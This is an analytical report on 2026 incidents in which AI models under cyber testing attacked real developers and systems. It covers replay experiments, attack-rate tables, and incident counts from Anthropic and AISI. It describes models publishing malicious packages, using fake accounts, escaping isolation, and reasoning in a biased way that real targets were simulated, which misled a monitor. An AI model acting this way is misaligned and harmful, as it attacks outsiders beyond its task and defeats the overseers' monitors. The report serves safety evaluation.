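Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with break-ins so easy that the test measured willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained in settings that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that willingness depends on training as well as the test set-up. However, the simulation reproduced only parts of the original attack, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models would have behaved better than OpenAI's in the same situation.

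### Access by mistake and access by design

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes Anthropic's incidents, where a configuration error left internet access open, from AISI's, where the testers had opened it deliberately. The model could reach real systems in both cases, but the developer has to fix different things in each.

This kind of mistake can disable several protections at once, because testers who believe a model is offline have little reason to watch for attacks on outsiders or tell the model which outside systems are off limits. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has since added monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

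AISI knew the agents had internet access, which they needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Because the agents were certain to be connected in these tests, safety depended on the model's inclinations and on outsiders. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building controls that allow only some connections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

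The OpenAI model itself got through the barrier that isolated it. When a model can do this, "able" and "connected" are not independent events, because a more skilled model is more likely to get past the barrier. A developer can't treat isolation as an independent safeguard unless it has tested the barrier against a model at least as skilled as the one being isolated.

The kind of access also affects what the model could reasonably have believed. The prompts in Anthropic's tests included the false statement that there was no internet, which gave the models some reason to think that anything they reached was part of the exercise. AISI's agents had less reason to think this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one agent reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", although it apparently still decided that the developers there were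 part of the test.

### Misaligned or mistaken?

Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. If the models sincerely and reasonably believed that their targets were simulated, the incidents point more to a problem with test security than to a propensity hazard. Anthropic took roughly that view in July, calling the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

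The evidence against an honest mistake is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of information from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but mostly didn't while pursuing the task.

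Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue. When the edits strengthened the signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

When Anthropic made a blunter edit, inserting a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

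AISI ran a similar experiment on its own incident. Long runs exceed a model's memory, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added as many as 16 statements to this summary, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its actions.

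Mythos 5 attacked in every run observed, even with all 16 added statements. But with about four of them, it said more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

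Placement may partly explain why one sentence stopped the model in Anthropic's replays while 16 statements had no effect in AISI's. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output the model had received, whereas AISI's statements were in a summary of earlier work that also contained contrary claims. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If placement explains the difference, a clear rule at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

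Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every example they found favoured a simulation. For instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Ordinary confusion should also produce some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

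Both investigations are limited by their heavy dependence on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions. Anthropic found that the wording of a question could change the answer. For example, Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that its answer was private. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave some hints that it doubted its own claims to be in a simulation, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

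The other models failed in different ways. When asked, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company 89% of the time. Its mistake was about whether it was allowed to access the company's system. In replays, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut contact with the real system from about 69% of replays to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. A stronger note from the operator stopped the contact completely.

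The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but this is weak evidence that it behaves well after an honest error, because in replays from that point it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic can't tell whether the model would eventually have stopped in most of the other replays or carried on indefinitely.

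A mistaken belief therefore explains part of what happened, but it does little to excuse Mythos 5, which continued when the evidence changed and stopped reliably only when it was very hard to deny that the environment was real. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated also offers little reassurance if it can convince itself that the real internet is a simulation. AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

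Biased reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors reviews completed work, including the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. On the fault tree, biased reasoning is a shared cause of both "attempts" and "not stopped", even when the model doesn't intend to deceive. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

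### Do newer models attack less?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Anthropic built its own simulations and counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, including faking an identity.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
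| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not included |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not included |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 clearly attacked less than it did, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). OpenAI's models attacked more with each generation. The two sets of rates differ greatly for the same models, partly because they measure different actions and partly because the AI that ran Anthropic's simulations was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

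The newer Anthropic models also identified the purpose of AISI's test much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose 45% of the time. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

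If Opus 5 is as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 was, at 60%, but never attacks when it recognises an alignment test, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its attack rate down to 1%. That seems high, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this rough calculation doesn't rule out test recognition as the explanation.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training helps. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy more training on tasks where the right response is to accept failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy scored 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left an early set of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the version without them more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. Both scores come from simulations,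 though, so the comparison doesn't fully resolve AISI's doubt.

A model can also look worse than it is if it misbehaves because it can tell the test is simulated. Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish awareness of a simulation from awareness of an alignment test, which is more likely to make a model behave well. A model can have both kinds of awareness, and nobody has measured their net effect.

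A low attack rate may also reflect limited ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while the other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore weak evidence that it is well aligned, and a more skilled model with the same inclinations could score much higher. Järviniemi and colleagues think differences in ability may partly explain why attacks increased from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across OpenAI's three models.

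### What the incident counts can show

Anthropic's July search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in six runs, or one run in about 23,500. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search.

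Neither figure gives a definitive rate of such behaviour. The larger total includes many runs that gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. Even in many of the 141,000, the model may never have discovered that it had internet access. Anthropic was also looking for cases of similar or worse severity, so the count excludes milder ones. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled a Claude-based monitor, so Claude might miss similar cases in this review too, although it did find all four known incidents again.

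Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8%), a rate about 1,900 times Anthropic's one in 23,500. The count was 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0 of 44 for the other five models combined. AISI's exercises were hard, it deliberately gave agents internet access, and some of its prompts made the task look impossible. Some agents also reused what others had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the 21% is less precise than it would be from 43 separate trials.

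To estimate the risk in ordinary use, an assessor would need three probabilities:

P(incident in a session) = P(a tempting situation arises) × P(the model acts on it) × P(nothing stops it)

The tests provide evidence only about the second factor, how often a model makes an attempt when a situation tempts it. AISI's figure for this is 21%. If a tempting situation arises in one session in a million and safeguards miss 1% of attempts, an incident would happen about once in 480 million sessions, or roughly every five days for a product with 100 million sessions a day. The one-in-a-million and 1% rates are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the incident rate by the same factor.

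Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. But in its own simulations of ordinary software and data tasks that a model couldn't finish within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The inclination extends beyond hacking exercises, so the risk in everyday work depends on how often a task can't be finished within the rules and what access the model has then.

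Outside investigators may improve on these estimates. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from other periods and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review, but METR had not yet reported on them when AISI published its own findings in October. It would be especially useful to know how many of each model's runs had internet access, and in how many of those the model noticed.
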